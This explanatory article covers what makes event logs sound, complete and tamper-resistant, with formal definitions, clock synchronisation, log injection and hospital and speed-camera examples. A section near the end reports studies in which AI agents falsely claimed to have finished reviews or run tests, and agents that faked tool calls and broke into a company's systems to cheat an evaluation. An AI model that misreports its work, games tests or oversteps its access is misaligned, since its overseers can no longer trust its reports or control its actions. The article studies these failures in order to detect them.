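# Event recordings as evidence: soundness, completeness and tamper-resistance

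## What makes a recording usable as evidence

An event recording is a stored account of what happened in or around a system, made as it happened. Servers log who signed in and which files they opened. Airliners carry flight recorders, and many cars keep a few seconds of speed and braking data from around a crash. More recently, developers of AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf, for example by sending emails or querying databases) have begun to log the agents' actions. An *event* is something that happens at a particular time, such as a driver pressing a brake. A *log* is a stored sequence of entries, each a claim that an event happened, and a *recorder* is the software or device that observes events and writes the log.

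After an accident, a break-in or a dispute, investigators consult the log because memory is unreliable and the people involved often have a stake in the outcome. The log's value as evidence depends on whether its entries are true, whether any are missing, and whether anyone has changed the log since they were recorded.

### A cleaning robot and a broken vase

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) illustrates the problem with an example. Someone puts a vase in the middle of an otherwise empty room, starts a cleaning robot, and returns an hour later to find the vase in pieces. The robot is the obvious suspect, but nobody saw it hit anything. A cat could have come in through an open window, or a light earthquake could have tipped the vase over.

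The robot has bumper sensors and may have kept an internal log. In the example, the log records a start command at 5 seconds and "BUMP" at 35, 70 and 90 seconds. Even if these entries are all true, they don't establish whether the robot hit the vase, because a wall triggers the same sensor and this robot normally bumps into walls. An expert could learn more from a causal analysis of the timing, but the robot may still have hit the cat, and the frightened cat may have jumped into the vase. The answer might be clear if the designers had also logged the robot's position every five seconds, or how much resistance the bumper met. But they would have had to think of this beforehand, and Kacianka and colleagues doubt that any designer can list every relevant event in advance. They recommend log formats that engineers can extend later.

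An outside observer records events without influencing them. Examples are a camera on the wall, a neighbour at the window and, according to the paper, an aircraft's voice recorder. Such observers often pick up things nobody planned for. But a neighbour can lie, someone can doctor the video, and both camera and neighbour may miss a light earthquake. Often there is no outside observer. An operating system can watch a program, but a diving robot or a long-distance truck mostly works unobserved. Whether an observer counts as "outside" also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An operating system's log is outside the program being monitored but inside the company that owns the computer.

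Kacianka and colleagues set the same three requirements for both kinds of recording. The recording should be *sound*, meaning that the recorded facts actually happened. It should be *complete*, meaning that it contains every fact that happened and should be in it. It should also be *tamper-proof*, meaning that nothing can modify it afterwards, "be it by fire, water, or malicious adversaries". They also require the recording process to be efficient, meaning that logging must not impair the use of the system.

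The paper presents these requirements as what it "seems natural" to ask, with little argument, but soundness and completeness do have established precedents. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites the international auditing standard ISA 315, which separates "occurrence" (the events in the books happened) from "completeness" (the books contain every event).

Efficiency conflicts with completeness because recording each event takes time and storage, but any event that designers leave out may be needed for a later explanation. The overhead can be small. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they run and keeps a protected record of them. That is very short compared with the time a language model usually takes to answer. The overhead matters more on a robot with a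 small battery and a slow processor.

### Complete according to which rule?

Most of the difficulty in the completeness requirement is deciding what "should be" logged. Nobody can log everything, and few people would want to read a log that long. Completeness therefore needs a *logging specification*, a rule that fixes which events the recorder must log and in what detail.

Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, take their example of such a rule from hospitals. A medical records system blocks staff from certain sensitive operations, such as viewing particular patients' records. In an emergency a doctor can "break the glass", that is, override the block, on the understanding that the system will log what the doctor does next. The rule is to record every read of a patient information file that follows an override, along with the identity of the user who broke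 the glass. In logical notation, for all times *t* and *s*, users *u* and files *d*:

Reads(*u*, *d*, *t*) ∧ Overrides(*u*, *s*) ∧ *s* < *t* ∧ PatientFile(*d*) ⟹ MustLog(*u*, *d*, *t*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". If file *d* holds patient information, and user *u* breaks the glass at time *s* and reads *d* at a later time *t*, then the log must contain an entry for that read.

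A reader learns very little from hearing that a log is complete without seeing the rule that determines what must be logged. Suppose a nurse reads forty files in a shift under ordinary permissions and never uses the override. An empty log of that shift is complete under the hospital rule, but it lacks forty entries under a rule that requires an entry for every read. The rule can also be narrowed without outsiders noticing. In a sample policy that Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues wrote for OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, the rule covers only users with a low security level. A user with a high level could use the override and read every file in the hospital, and an empty log would still be complete.

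The rule is also separate from later queries of the log, such as "who read this patient's files?" When the doctor reads a file, nobody knows whether that patient's details will later leak, so the log has to include all reads after an override. Querying a sound and complete log gives the same answer as querying an ideal log, which is the practical reason for wanting both properties. But this helps only if the rule covers the right information. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows that an agent called a database, but not the query or the data returned. A recorder could produce such a log while following its rule exactly.

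Bad logging rules seem to be common. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues cite earlier work that found major health record systems did not log enough to determine whether they complied with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. *When is logging sufficient*, a 2025 paper, observes that most previous studies dealt with preserving, filtering and interpreting logs, but did not address what the logs should contain.

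### The formal definitions

With a rule in hand, Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues can define both properties exactly. For an execution trace τ, a logging specification *LS* and a log *L*:

- *L* is sound if ⌊*L*⌋ ≤ *LS*(τ)
- *L* is complete if *LS*(τ) ≤ ⌊*L*⌋

The symbol τ (tau) stands for the trace, the sequence of states a program passes through as it runs. *The Theory and Practice of Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2015), a longer report on the same work, calls the trace "a complete record of program execution". Investigators need the log because they almost never have the trace.

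*LS* is a function that represents a logging rule, such as the hospital rule. It maps a trace τ to the information that a log of that run should contain. *LS*(τ) is the same whether the recorder worked correctly, made errors or was switched off. *L* is the log that actually exists.

The half-brackets ⌊ ⌋, which elsewhere in mathematics mean rounding down, here stand for translating a trace or a log into the information it carries, so that a text file, a database table and a run of a program can be compared. The translation must also be lossless, meaning that two different logs never translate into the same information.

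The sign ≤ means "contains no more information than". More exactly, *X* ≤ *Y* holds when combining *X* with *Y* gives just *Y*. If both inequalities hold, the log contains exactly the information the rule requires, and the paper calls the log correct. The paper also proves that an automatic method of rewriting programs can produce correct logs for a certain class of rules.

Amir-Mohammadian and Yousefi Zowj, in *An Implementation Model for Correct Audit Logging in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the definitions to machines with moving parts. Their example is a self-driving car that must log the speed, time and place of hard braking. They read ⌊*L*⌋ ≤ *LS*(τ) as saying that what is in the log is necessary, and *LS*(τ) ≤ ⌊*L*⌋ as saying that it is sufficient.

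As the word "necessity" implies, formal soundness is stricter than soundness in the vase example. Suppose the hospital's log contains a true entry for a read that took place before the override. The read happened, but the rule did not require an entry for it. ⌊*L*⌋ therefore contains something that *LS*(τ) lacks, and the log fails the formal test. The stricter test is reasonable, because an overfull log slows the system down and becomes "write only", meaning that nobody ever reads it. For an investigator, though, the looser sense is still the better one, and a log is sound when every entry in it is true of what happened. A surplus true entry is a nuisance, but a false one can end a doctor's career.

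### Five events, four logs

A small invented case shows how the properties come apart. One evening a doctor named Okafor does five things on the hospital's system:

1. 21:02: reads the file of patient 17, with ordinary permission
2. 21:05: breaks the glass
3. 21:07: reads the file of patient 40
4. 21:09: reads the file of patient 41
5. 21:12: reads the file of patient 58

The hospital rule requires entries for the reads at 21:07, 21:09 and 21:12. It doesn't require one for the read at 21:02, which came before the override, or for the override, which is not a read. *LS*(τ) is therefore three reads, with Okafor's name on each. Here are four logs that an investigator might find.

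| Log | Contents | Sound? | Complete? | Unchanged since writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads of 40, 41 and 58 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Reads of 40, 41 and 58, and a read of 63 that never took place | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Reads of 40 and 58 | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Originally the same as A; next morning someone changed "41" to "14" | No | No | No |

Log D was correct when the recorder wrote it. A single later alteration removed the record of a read of patient 41 and added a false record of a read of patient 14. If patient 41's diagnosis appears in a newspaper, a query on log D for who read that patient's file will return no readers.

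Nobody has altered logs B and C, yet B contains a false entry and C has a gap. In B, the recorder may have written its entry when Okafor requested a file, before the database refused the request. In C, the recorder may have been overloaded at 21:09. Even perfect protection against later changes would have preserved both errors along with the true entries.

A log can also be sound and complete after someone has altered it. If an administrator notices the gap in C and types in the missing read by hand, the log becomes sound and complete, but a court might reasonably distrust it because it was altered. The formal definitions compare a log with a trace and do not cover what happens to the log afterwards. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues explicitly exclude that problem from their scope.

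Failures like B and C can happen without malice. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) deals with the component that permits or blocks an AI agent's actions and records each decision. If that component returns "allow" and the record of the decision is lost, the action runs and leaves no evidence, as in C. If it records a decision it never delivered, the log lists an action that may never have run, as in B. The same few lines of code can cause either failure, depending on whether a crash or network fault occurs before or after the component writes the record.

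### Proof, resistance and evidence

A *tamper-proof* record cannot change after its recorder has written it. Real systems only approach this ideal, since fire can destroy any disk. A *tamper-resistant* record is hard to change or delete, such as one kept in a recorder with a steel case or on a disc that the drive can write only once. A *tamper-evident* record may be easy to change, but a later check will detect the change. If someone wipes a tamper-evident log, the check will show the hospital that the log is gone but will not restore it.

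Zhao lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims that operators commonly make about AI agents, but says no check can establish that logs are tamper-proof. An auditor can, however, compare the entries with cryptographic values, some of which another party holds. Most of these comparisons rely on three cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short value, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from data of any length. Changing "41" to "14" in a log changes its hash, and with a good formula nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash. Because the formula needs no secret, anyone who rewrites the log can also compute a new hash for it. Comparing the log's current hash with the original therefore reveals tampering only if the original is stored where the forger cannot change it.

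A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a tag computed from a message and a secret key. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for an altered entry. But checking a tag requires the same key, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. A hospital can use MACs to confirm that no intruder changed its log, but a patient's lawyer would still have to trust the hospital, which could have changed entries and computed new tags.

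A *digital signature* avoids this problem by using two keys. The signer signs the log with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge one. The check identifies only the key that produced the signature, so an outsider must find out by other means who controlled that key when the log was signed.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections in four levels. The lowest level is no protection. The second is an append-only log, where the system will not delete or reorder entries. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Signed logs rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

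Signatures become less secure over time, which matters for records that may come before a court decades later. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the "post-quantum" standards of the American standards body NIST, which rest on different mathematics. The statement names no algorithms, so a hospital cannot tell from it whether its own signatures are at risk.

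A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms, which include those used for digital signatures (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Otto also describes separate Anthropic research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the newer standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. The research led to no practical break, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. Once someone can forge signatures under an old scheme, a valid signature is no longer evidence that a log was made in 2016 rather than faked last week. Anyone who keeps signed logs for the long term should expect to protect them again under a newer scheme before the old one fails.

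Even a flawless signature covers only the records the signer submits for signing. Zhao constructs a case in which an AI agent's hash-chained, signed log passes every check and contains three emails, while the mail server's log shows four from the same account. In an experiment Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's controlling software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected, since a hash chain compares entries only with each other and not with the events they describe.

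### Who might falsify the record

The best way to protect a recording depends on who might tamper with it. The usual suspect is an intruder who breaks into a computer, gains administrator privileges and deletes the entries that show how they did it. The intruder can't delete entries that the recorder has already sent to another machine, unless they break into that machine too.

The operator is a harder case, because the operator owns the machine, employs the administrators and usually holds the keys. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) considers a customer who runs a program on somebody else's server and does not trust the server. The customer has a reliable, separately collected trace of requests and responses, plus the server's own logs, which might be false. The problem is how to use those logs to verify that the responses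 really came from running the program. An untrusted log can therefore still be useful if there is an independent record to check it against.

A manufacturer can falsify logs in advance by designing the recorder to leave out embarrassing details. Kacianka and colleagues note that if a robot's maker sold it for use in rooms with vases, the maker may be responsible for not having built in a way to detect them. The same maker typically also writes the software that determines what is logged when a bumper touches something. If the software omits embarrassing details, every hash and signature on the logs will still check out, because nobody has altered them.

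The recorded program may also undermine the recording. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues assume that a program's authors may have written it to avoid, confuse or subvert the logging that others add to it. They trust the compiler, the rewriting method and the environment in which the program runs. Subverted logging is a practical concern with AI agents, since an agent often records the approvals for its own actions. In Zhao's constructed case, an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email to an outside address, while the server that issues permissions has no grant for it. The entry establishes that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the agent's log is not enough to determine whether the user meant to approve that email with that attachment.

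## Whether an entry matches what happened

An entry can become false at several points between the event and the log. For example, on an English motorway where the speed limit varies with traffic, a sensor measures a car's speed, software compares it with the limit on the overhead sign, a camera photographs the number plate, and a clock supplies the time. The entry might read "58 mph, limit 50, plate AB12 CDE, 08:14:03". Any of these four values can be wrong even if the other three are right.

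For several years, some variable speed cameras occasionally recorded drivers as speeding against a limit that had already changed. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) attributes the errors to a slight delay between the cameras and their signs. The transport minister Simon Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, told Parliament that this had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, out of roughly 6 million activations of the affected cameras. That is about one false entry in 2,300. The problem came to light in 2025 only after somebody challenged a speeding offence on the M5.

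The error rate was low by the standards of most logs, but false entries looked just like true ones. Police forces therefore had to cancel pending cases, including tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, whether or not the fault had affected them.

### Sensing and interpretation

A sensor responds to a physical quantity, such as pressure on a robot's bumper, which is rarely what an investigator wants to know about. A car that measures its speed from the rotation of its wheels can log zero while it skids with the wheels locked. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies into restricted airspace. The pilot may have steered it there, someone may have hijacked it, or its location data may have been wrong, in which case its log of the route is wrong too.

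Software then turns the reading into a statement. "BUMP" stays close to what the sensor measured, while "Hit wall" would be an interpretation, which might be false in the room with the vase. Kacianka and colleagues suggest that an expert could interpret the bumps afterwards from their timing. Hits on walls usually come about 30 seconds apart, the time the robot needs to cross the room, or 5 seconds apart when it is turning, so a bump after 15 seconds would suggest something unexpected. The last two bumps in the robot's log are 20 seconds apart, which fits neither pattern, so the last bump may also be something unexpected.

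The expert can do this only because the log holds times and raw signals. If a recorder stores only its conclusion, nobody can check that conclusion. The speed camera therefore needs to keep the measured speed, the limit the software applied and the time the sign changed, as well as the verdict "speeding". Words like "approved" or "completed" in software logs need the same care, because a system can record a decision that was never carried out.

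### Attribution to a person or program

The number plate identifies a car, not its driver. Similarly, computer logs name accounts, network addresses and *processes* (running programs, which the operating system identifies by number), not the people using them. If Dr Okafor leaves a terminal unlocked and a colleague reads patient 41's file on it, the hospital's log will record a read by Okafor, which is accurate only about the account.

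The gap between the log and what happened widens when an investigator combines several entries into an account of events. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how programs that detect break-ins reason about time, describes an attack in which someone steals a credential (a password or login key) on machine A and uses it to enter machine B. The log provides less support for each step than it seems to.

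| What the log records | What an investigator would conclude | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Process *p* read file *f* on A | *p* obtained a stored credential | *f* held the credential and the read returned it |
| Data flowed from *p* to process *q* | *q* has the credential | The flow carried the credential and not other data |
| User *u* logged on to B from address *a* | *u* used the stolen credential, after the theft | The credential is the same one, *a* belongs to A, and the clocks are close enough to order the two events |
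| Process *r* sent data out of B | Somebody took A's data | *r* belongs to *u*'s session, and the data came from A |

The accusation can be false even if every entry in the left column is true. Identifiers can also mislead. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so "process 4312" may be one program at nine o'clock and another at noon. Heinzl and Nissl found only one system that handled reused identifiers, and it did so for files.

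Better logging can reduce uncertainty about who acted under an account, but it can't eliminate it. Giving each AI agent its own account separates the agent's actions from its user's. Showing who used a hospital account takes evidence from outside the log, such as a door record or testimony from a colleague who was in the room.

### Text that outsiders supply

Some of what goes into a log comes from people with a reason to falsify it. When a login fails, many servers record the username that the visitor typed. Suppose the server keeps a plain text file with one entry per line:

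`08:14:03 login failed user=smith`

An attacker can enter a username consisting of "smith", a line break, and the text "08:14:04 login ok user=okafor". If the server copies this into its log unaltered, the log gains a second line that falsely shows a successful login by Okafor. The attacker doesn't need access to the log to do this.

The remedy is to store entries as structured fields. The server puts everything the visitor typed into a field called "user" and encodes the line break as ordinary characters. Any program that reads the log then finds one failed login with an odd username. Text from outside has also caused worse problems than forged lines. SecurityWeek's *Why Hackers Love Logs* recalls the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, in which the widely used logging library Log4j treated a certain pattern in logged text as an instruction to fetch and run code. An attacker could trigger the flaw with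 just a failed login that had the pattern as its username.

Structured fields do not help if an outsider can submit whole entries. Malware analyst Pieter Arntz told SecurityWeek that logs usually have weak protection because several sources need to write to them. The program that collects entries should therefore check who is sending them. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), for example, set rules for the "consolidated tape", a single feed that combines prices and trades from many trading venues. They require senders to prove their identity with credentials or certificates, and they fix the format of each field, down to the twelve characters of a security's code.

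Authentication establishes who sent an entry but not whether it is true. The main text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), accounts for bad data from properly identified senders by requiring the tape's operator to run automatic price and volume alerts and to flag trades that look wrong.

### Clocks and the order of events

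A timestamp can refer to different moments. Heinzl and Nissl separate *event time*, when the event happened according to the recorder, from *observation time*, when the entry reached the system that analyses it. If a network fault delays an entry by an hour, the two differ by an hour. The EU's trading data has separate fields for when a trade happened, when its record reached the tape's operator and when it was published. An intruder can also change a file's dates to make a new file look old, though an independent audit log may still record the change. A mismatch between the log and the file's date suggests tampering but doesn't prove it, because some harmless operations also preserve old dates.

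The clock itself can also be wrong. Its *offset* is the difference between its reading and the true time, and its *drift* is the rate at which the offset grows. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second gains about 1.7 seconds a day. Without correction, it would be 300 milliseconds fast in a little over four hours.

Suppose machine A's clock is 300 ms fast and machine B's is correct. A sends B a message:

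| Event | True time | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | 10.000 s | 10.300 s |
| B receives | 10.050 s | 10.050 s |

Sorted by timestamp, the combined log shows B receiving the message 250 ms before A sent it. That order is impossible, so an investigator can tell that the timestamps are wrong and infer that A's clock is ahead of B's by at least 250 ms. But if the two entries had recorded a file deletion on A and a login on B, the reversed order would have looked normal.

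Heinzl and Nissl give the condition under which timestamps alone settle the order. If A's clock is never wrong by more than δ_A and B's by more than δ_B, the order is certain only when

|T_A − T_B| > δ_A + δ_B

where T_A and T_B are the two timestamps. With bounds of 300 ms for A and 10 ms for B, the timestamps would have to differ by more than 310 ms. They differ by 250 ms, so they establish nothing about the order.

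Synchronisation makes these bounds smaller. In the usual method, A notes the time *t*₁ at which it sends a request, B notes the arrival *t*₂ and the time of its reply *t*₃, and A notes the reply's arrival *t*₄. The difference between B's clock and A's is then approximately

θ = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

Suppose B replies at 10.080 s and the reply also takes 50 ms. A receives it at a true time of 10.130 s and stamps it 10.430 s. The formula gives (−0.250 − 0.350) / 2 = −0.300, so B is 300 ms behind A, and A can correct its clock. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long. If one message took nearly all of the 100 ms total transit time, the estimate would be off by nearly 50 ms. Some error always remains after synchronisation, and the clocks start drifting again immediately.

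The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 how to order some events without any clock. Event *a* *happened before* event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in these cases:

- *a* and *b* occurred in the same process, and *a* came first
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt
- there is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, Lamport calls the events concurrent, meaning nothing in the system determines which came first. To record the happened-before order, each process keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event and sends the current value with every message. A process that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the one it received. If A's counter is at 7 when it sends a message and B's is at 3, B logs the receipt as 8, so the receipt sorts after the sending however wrong A's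 clock is.

If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number, but a lower number does not show that *a* came first. An event numbered 5 on a third machine may have no connection with either of the others. The method also accounts only for messages that the system records. If an employee phones an accomplice, who then logs in elsewhere, the counters will not reflect the call.

Designers of intrusion detectors seem to give all this little thought. For their survey, Heinzl and Nissl selected 175 papers and checked 160 of them in full. None of the systems they sampled states a numerical limit on the clock error left after synchronisation, although ordering events across machines by timestamps alone depends on such a limit. Some older systems, mostly from 2000 to 2006, stated the requirement in words. Heinzl and Nissl do not know why this became less common, but suggest that researchers who test on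 stored datasets may never have to consider the question. They cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, which found that only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

Financial regulators are much stricter. The EU regulation on trading data also sets limits for clocks, which have applied since 2 March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025) gives its final number as 2025/1155. The limits are distances from UTC, the international time standard:

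| Activity | Maximum error | Timestamp precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trading venue that takes over 1 ms to process and acknowledge an order | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Trading venue that takes 1 ms or less | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Firm using high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Firm trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

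By the rule above, timestamps from two of the fastest venues show which of two trades came first only if they are more than 200 microseconds apart. The required precision is a thousand times finer than the permitted error. The extra digits help to order events within one venue, but they make comparisons between venues look more exact than they are. The regulation is lenient with voice trading because people agree such a trade first and enter it into the system afterwards, so a better clock would mostly measure the moment of entry more exactly. For the same reason, trading venues and firms must identify the exact point in their systems where the timestamp is applied, and review the arrangements at least once a year.

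### An agent's account of its own work

AI agents commonly leave two records of a job. The agent writes a final report for its user, and the surrounding software logs the agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, as they happen. The report is entirely the model's own interpretation of its work.

An agent's final report often disagrees with the record of its tool calls. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with their tool calls. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it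 did not mention the gap.

The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%. These rates come from five deliberately demanding tasks, so they shouldn't be taken as general error rates for agents. The finding that matters for evidence is that agents commonly reported complete work whether or not they had completed it.

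Real projects show the same kind of mismatch. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only text searches through the test files and no test runs. Another reported creating a numbered request to merge its code, but its log contained no such command. It is hard to tell from their data how often this happens, because they used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the claims. On a sample of 99, the model accepted 67% and a human reader accepted 36%. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts. User complaints give another rough indication of how common such misreports are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that users describe, classes 679 user reports, or 10.3%, as cases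 where an agent misstated what it had done.

An agent's report may deserve more weight when it admits a shortfall than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and in all nine the builder had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but courts have long applied similar reasoning to people, treating a statement against the speaker's interest as easier to believe.

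The tool log is the better record, but it shows only what the tools did, not whether the job succeeded. *AgentSWE* notes that a "completed" entry does not show that the files reached the intended state. The log also has to be kept where the agent cannot tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

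### Calibration and independent logs

*Calibration* means comparing a sensor or clock with a more reliable reference and correcting for the difference. It can also be done after the event. Forensic examiners work out how wrong a seized computer's clock was using what Heinzl and Nissl call time anchors, which are events whose time is known from another source. But calibration covers only the part that somebody tests. Checking the English cameras' speed readings would not have exposed a delay between the cameras and the signs.

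A second sensor can catch errors that calibration misses. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third may show which. It helps if the sensors work on different principles. A second bumper on the cleaning robot couldn't tell a wall from a vase either, but a camera might.

Agreement between logs is stronger evidence still, provided they are independent. Suppose each of two logs has a 1% chance of containing a particular false entry. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both contain it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as a common clock or a common piece of code, that puts the false entry into both logs with probability *c*. The chance that both are wrong becomes

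*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01²

For *c* = 0.001 this is about 1 in 900, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand times makes false agreement eleven times as likely. If both logs copy the same sensor, the second adds nothing, and the chance of false agreement is back to 1%.

Shared sources are easy to overlook. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) counts 154 affected cameras. Two of them might have recorded the same driver as speeding, and both could have been wrong for the same reason. A copy of a server's log on another machine protects against deletion but reproduces every false entry. In Britain's Post Office scandal, printouts from the Horizon accounting system could not confirm figures that Horizon had got wrong.

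When records of an AI agent's work share a source, that source is often the model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than the logged actions. An investigator might take agreement between the plan and the report as confirmation, even though the same model wrote both. A main agent also adds no confirmation when it repeats what its helper agents told it.

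SecurityWeek quotes a security architect's advice to log each exchange on both the client and the server, and to put a separate machine between them to keep the record if the server's logging is inadequate. For an agent that sends email, this means comparing its tool log with the mail server's. But if the tool wrote "sent" because the mail server replied "accepted", both entries depend on the mail server, and neither shows that the message reached anyone's inbox.

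## Whether every required event is recorded

An investigator can check a false entry against other evidence, but can only detect a missing entry by knowing from another source that it should exist. Suppose an AI agent's log has no entry for an email to a customer. The agent may never have sent one, or it may have sent one by a route that the recorder doesn't cover. The recorder may also have been too overloaded to store the entry.

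### Which records were due

The formal definition of completeness depends on the trace of a run. Investigators rarely have this trace, so they must work out from other evidence which records should exist. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for doing this.

In this model, certain events trigger a duty to produce a record. Sending a command to an outside service, for example, triggers a duty to record the final result. The rule that sets the duty specifies who may supply the record, what it must contain, which request it must refer to, and when it must reach the assessor. The duty exists even if nobody produces the record.

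The recording duties also depend on what happened to the request. In the paper's example, someone asks a system to disable an account called sp-17. The system may refuse, or it may send the command to the service that manages accounts.

| Record | Due if the system refuses | Due if the system sends the command |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Yes | Yes |
| The exact command prepared from it | Yes | Yes |
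| The decision to allow or refuse | Yes | Yes |
| The final refusal, with a reason | Yes | No |
| Acceptance of the command for sending | No | Yes |
| The sending of the command | No | Yes |
| A scheduled status check | No | Yes |
| The final result | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** |

The recording of a refused request is complete with four records. It has no record of a final result because the system never sent a command that could have had one. The assessor does need positive evidence of the refusal, such as the refusal record. Otherwise, anyone could delete the last few entries for an executed request and argue from their absence that the system must have refused it.

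A duty with deadline *d* is due at assessment time *t* if *d* ≤ *t*. A record covers the duty if the assessor has it at time *t* and it meets all the rule's conditions. The assessor can then give one of three answers:

- *Incomplete*: at least one due duty has no valid record, and the assessor has good grounds to say that none exists among the records available to them.
- *Complete within scope*: the assessor has good grounds to believe that the list of duties is full, and every due duty has a valid record.
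- *Unknown*: the evidence supports neither of the other answers.

One proven gap is enough for the answer "incomplete", even if other questions remain open. If every duty on the list has a record but the assessor isn't sure that the list is full, the answer is "unknown" rather than "complete".

Whether the account is complete can change with time. In the example, the system sends the command at time 7, and the record of the final result is due by time 30. At time 31 the assessor has six of the seven records, so the account is incomplete. The last record arrives at time 40, so the account is complete at time 41, but the report still shows the missed deadline. The late record has a creation time of 25, so an assessor who relied on that timestamp would wrongly conclude that it had arrived on time.

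Wu and Zhang also distinguish between failing to find a record and showing that it isn't there. A search may find nothing because the index was faulty or the record had passed its retention date. If the system tried to disable sp-17 several times, the assessor needs a reliable list of attempts, because a full set of records for one attempt doesn't show whether the records of the others are complete.

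The paper's cases are all invented, and they assume that the list of triggers is complete and that the assessor has kept every record received. These are the hardest facts to establish in practice, so an assessor with a real case will probably often have to answer "unknown".

Proving that an entry is missing doesn't establish why it is missing. The event may have happened where the recorder couldn't observe it, the recorder may have observed it without writing an entry, or the entry may have disappeared later. The entry may also still exist somewhere the assessor can't look.

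### Putting the recorder where events must pass

To capture every required event, a recorder must cover every path by which such an event can happen. A 1972 US Air Force study led by James Anderson described a similar requirement in computer security. Its *reference monitor* checks each attempt by a user or program to use a file or other resource. The monitor must run on every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A recorder needs the same properties, although it logs events rather than allowing or blocking them.

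A recorder collects events through *hooks*, which are points in a program where the recorder's code also runs. Suppose a doctor opens patient 41's file. The medical records application calls one of its own functions, which calls a function in a shared library (code that many programs use for common jobs). The library then makes a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and network. Developers can put a hook at any of these three calls.

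A hook in the application can record the most meaningful entry, such as "Okafor read patient 41 after an override". But it covers only the code paths where a developer put it, and it misses an administrator who bypasses the application and opens the database directly. Azahari (2025) observes in *Reliability of Application-Generated Data for Security Evidence* that developers usually design application logs for debugging, so security-sensitive operations may go partly or wholly unlogged, particularly during failures and attacks.

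A hook in a shared library covers every program that loads the library, without changes to the programs. It can also capture data before the program encrypts it. But if a program carries its own copy of the library's code or makes system calls itself, the hook never runs.

The kernel is the hardest recording point to bypass, because an ordinary program can't open a file or a network connection without it. But kernel log entries carry less meaning. An entry might show that process 4312 read 8,192 bytes from a database file, with no mention of Okafor or patient 41. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, add that an attack confined to a program's own memory may not show up in the kernel, though the attacker's next actions usually will.

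A recorder can also observe kernel events from outside the kernel, but these methods are easier to defeat. One method attaches a tracing program to the observed process. A process can have only one tracer at a time, so a malicious process can arrange its own tracer to prevent the recorder from attaching.

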